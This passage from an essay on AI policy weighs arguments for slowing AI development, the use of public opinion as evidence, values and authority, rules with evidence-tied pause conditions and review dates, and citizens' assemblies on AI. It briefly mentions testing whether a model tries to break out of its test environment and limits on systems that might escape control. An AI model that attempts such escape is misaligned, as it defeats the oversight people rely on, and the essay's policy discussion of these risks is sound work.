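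The last possibility is Trump's main objection. He told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and that he wants the United States to keep its lead over China. Reactors raised no such problem, because a country that gave up nuclear power didn't make its neighbors' reactors more dangerous. If the United States stopped building advanced AI and China didn't, Americans would still face much of the risk and have less say over it. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against a limited or negotiated slowdown. The employees who signed the July statement asked for international tools because they accept that no company or country can safely slow down far by itself.

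Nuclear history suggests that negotiation would be difficult. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. One work that Hatz reviews concludes that rivals won't think a plan fair if it locks in one country's advantage. Chinese leaders could raise the same objection to Amodei's approach, since he wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to American technology. The American and Chinese governments have at least taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

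### The argument for deferring to the public

The opposite argument goes like this:

1. Publics have foreseen harms that promoters denied.
2. People who would bear a risk have a right to refuse it.
3. The public would bear the risks of AI, and most people want it to slow down.
4. So governments should do what the public wants.

The strongest current proposal for giving the public a say is a 2025 statement whose signers include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* describes it as seeking an international ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is public approval and broad scientific consensus on its safety. This would let the public block superintelligence but not require anyone to build it. Amodei holds the milder view that society "must have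 a say" in how people use the technology.

The public has sometimes foreseen a technology's harms correctly, but citing only those cases makes it look like a more reliable forecaster than it is. People under the flight paths judged the sonic boom better than the supersonic airliner's promoters did, and people who expected to pay for cost overruns at nuclear plants were often right. But the public also feared being poisoned by food that wasn't poisonous, feared monsters from Harvard's laboratories, and barely noticed the danger of asbestos.

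The claim about consent is stronger because it doesn't depend on forecasting. A shopper who distrusts modified food can read the label and buy something else, but nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that affects everyone. If individuals can't refuse the risk for themselves, it seems fair to let them refuse it together.

A collective refusal also imposes something on people, since a cancer patient who would gladly accept some risk from AI in return for a cure can't opt out of a ban. That doesn't defeat the argument from consent, because companies are imposing the risk now without asking anyone, but a majority that refuses owes the patient a better reason than its discomfort. The argument also applies to people everywhere. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, and a Brazilian who would die in the same catastrophe has as good a claim to refuse the risk. No institution lets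 the world's people vote on this, and Lundgren and Tallberg's survey found no clear preference for safety over innovation in China.

The instruction to "do what the public wants" is incomplete, because whether most Americans choose a pause depends on the alternatives a pollster offers.

### Three uses of public opinion

Governments use public opinion in at least three ways, and a poor forecasting record matters very differently for each. Both arguments leave out these differences by treating public opinion as one thing to count or ignore.

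A poor record of foresight weakens public opinion most as evidence of how likely a harm is. A majority can still be informative if its members judge independently, as the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed. Suppose that 1,001 people each have a 52 percent chance of being right about whether a danger is serious. If they judge separately, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. If they all take their view from the same film, the majority will be right only 52 percent of the time, because the 1,001 opinions amount to one. If each person is right only 48 percent of the time, a majority of independent judges will be wrong about 90 percent of the time.

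Opinions about AI are not independent. Gardels argues that when AI leaders admit the danger, they make the public more anxious. If so, a government that treated the leaders' warnings and the public's fear as separate evidence would count some of it twice. The effect seems smaller than Gardels expects, since the share of Americans telling pollsters that AI was moving too fast barely changed between February and September 2026, despite the disclosures and the calls for a slowdown. But AI researchers had already been warning the public for years. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, a government should look at the incidents, the tests and the specialists' reasons, and give the polls very little weight.

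Public opinion can serve as evidence of what people value, because people know much more about what they want than about how a technology will behave. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) discusses a survey by Blue Rose Research of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, which found that they don't regard Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia as desirable. She also describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable and dependent on government welfare.

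Lin's forecast may be wrong. Lewis notes that earlier predictions of mass unemployment from automation all failed. But even if Lin understands the economics perfectly, he has no special knowledge of whether other people would be happy in the future he predicts. A government estimating the benefits of AI should listen to what those people say about it, because abundance is worth less than its promoters assume if people don't want it.

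A poor forecasting record still weakens this use a little, since people can misjudge how they will feel about something they haven't tried. Many people who dreaded test-tube babies came to accept them within weeks of the first birth. Values can also depend on factual beliefs. In the September poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, about eight in ten adults thought it very important for the government to protect workers, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Someone might rank competing with China low because they don't care who leads, or because they don't believe losing the lead would put them in danger. The second reason is a forecast and could be wrong.

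Public opinion can be a source of authority, because people in a democracy have a right to decide many things even if they decide badly. Austrians rejected a finished reactor by a tiny margin, and their government was right to obey whether or not the vote was wise. Experts aren't entitled to rule just because they may forecast better than voters. A poor forecasting record therefore hardly weakens the public's authority, though it's a good reason to give voters better information.

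Democratic authority over AI policy belongs to votes and to the laws that elected representatives pass, not to polls. The voters who blocked data centers in November had to choose between policies and live with the result, unlike the people who told a pollster that AI was moving too fast. But a majority may not take away a minority's basic rights, and a vote in one country doesn't bind another.

So the argument for discounting public opinion is, at most, a reason not to use polls to estimate danger. The argument for deferring to the public rests best on consent and authority, and the public's forecasting record has little bearing on either. A sensible division of labor is for specialists to estimate the size of the risk and for the public, through its representatives, to decide how much risk is acceptable.

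### Rules that make mistakes cheaper

Specialists and the public will both make mistakes about AI, so it makes sense to choose rules that do limited damage if they turn out to be wrong.

**Conditions tied to evidence.** A pause should end when something specific happens. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for many years, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances until development can continue without catastrophic risks. People could still use today's safe systems and so keep many of the benefits they already have, but the treaty would delay the cures that Amodei hopes for.

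The weakness is the condition for lifting the halt. If "without catastrophic risks" means no risk at all, nobody could meet it, just as no crop could meet the Philippine court's demand for full certainty. "Broad scientific consensus" is also hard to apply unless somebody says whose opinions count. A better condition names a test and an independent body to judge the result. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks. Amodei thinks stopping AI altogether is "infeasible and undesirable".

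Some of the researchers in Hatz's review would borrow a rule from nuclear safety, under which a developer has to show that certain risks are below a limit fixed in advance. The rule needs a margin for error, because Rasmussen's estimate of how often reactors melt down was about seven times too low. If lawmakers decided to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster a year, they could require a calculated chance of 1 in 100,000 or less to leave room for an error that large. Nobody yet has a method as good as Rasmussen's for AI, so the early limits will have to use simpler tests, such as whether a model tries to break out of its test environment.

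The American ban on supersonic flight over land outlasted the reasons for its form because nothing forced anyone to reconsider it. An expiry date guards against this by making a law lapse unless lawmakers renew it, but a necessary rule could then lapse because lawmakers are deadlocked. That risk is tolerable for a rule about chatbots in schools. It would be safer to keep a limit on systems that might escape control in force, and require lawmakers to publish a review and vote on it by a fixed date. The deadlines would also have to be short. Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a review every ten years would be far too infrequent.

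The proposed American limit on sonic booms targets the harm, which is noise, instead of the plane's speed. An equivalent rule for AI would punish a developer whose system breaks into other people's computers, whatever the system's size. Such a rule leaves harmless uses alone, but a penalty imposed afterwards comes too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

Regulators also need something they can check. The FAA banned supersonic speed partly because speed is easy to measure, and many of the researchers in Hatz's review want to control the advanced chips used for AI because chips are easier to track than software. A limit on chips has the same faults as a limit on speed. It would restrict some harmless projects, and it would become outdated as programmers learned to do more with fewer chips. Until there is a good test for the harm itself, a rough limit may be the best option, provided that developers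 who can demonstrate safety have a practical way to get an exemption.

### Asking people who have had time to think

A poll records what people think before they have had much reason to study the question. A citizens' panel gives a small group, chosen partly by lot, time and expert witnesses, then asks for recommendations. Several such panels have now considered AI.

One of the most recent citizens' assemblies met in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, to discuss AI in public services. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* reports that the organizers invited 5,000 residents aged 16 and over, and 376 applied. The organizers selected 78 of them to match the state's population in age, gender, origin, education and the size of the places they lived in. The members met on eight days between April 17 and June 23, 2026. Their recommendations included a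 chatbot to help people with questions about care, and they didn't try to keep AI out of public services.

The method has an obvious flaw because only 7.5 percent of those invited applied. People willing to spend eight days discussing AI probably differ from those who aren't, even if they are the same age and had the same kind of schooling. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people can only panic about technology.

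In Switzerland, organizers surveyed 734 French-speaking residents and then asked 40 randomly selected citizens to deliberate, according to *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, from the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The citizens made 20 proposals, mostly about privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. An Irish jury of 24 people spent the last months of 2024 on AI in health care and made 25 recommendations, based on the belief that AI should work alongside humans, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In Belgium, 60 citizens asked for a responsible but ambitious approach, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. These groups all accepted AI with conditions, much as the Cambridge review board did with gene splicing in 1977.

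Organizers can influence the outcome through the witnesses they invite and the questions they ask. Deliberative polls about chatbots have tended to make participants more optimistic about AI, while the audience at the Harvard talk on extinction became more worried. A panel should therefore hear from critics and supporters, and let both check the briefing papers. Researchers can also use control groups to see whether the discussion or the news changed people's minds. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one such event in October 2025, when 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people. The researchers compared their answers with those of control groups.

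Panels are also slow by the standards of AI companies. The German assembly took nearly ten weeks, and the Cambridge board took four months. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent British assembly on AI, which could respond faster because it wouldn't have to be set up each time. Its members would also need influence. The Cambridge board could only advise, but the city had halted the research while it deliberated, so the councilors had to respond to its advice. A government could give an AI panel similar influence by asking it, before each review date, whether lawmakers should renew, loosen or tighten the limits on the most powerful systems.
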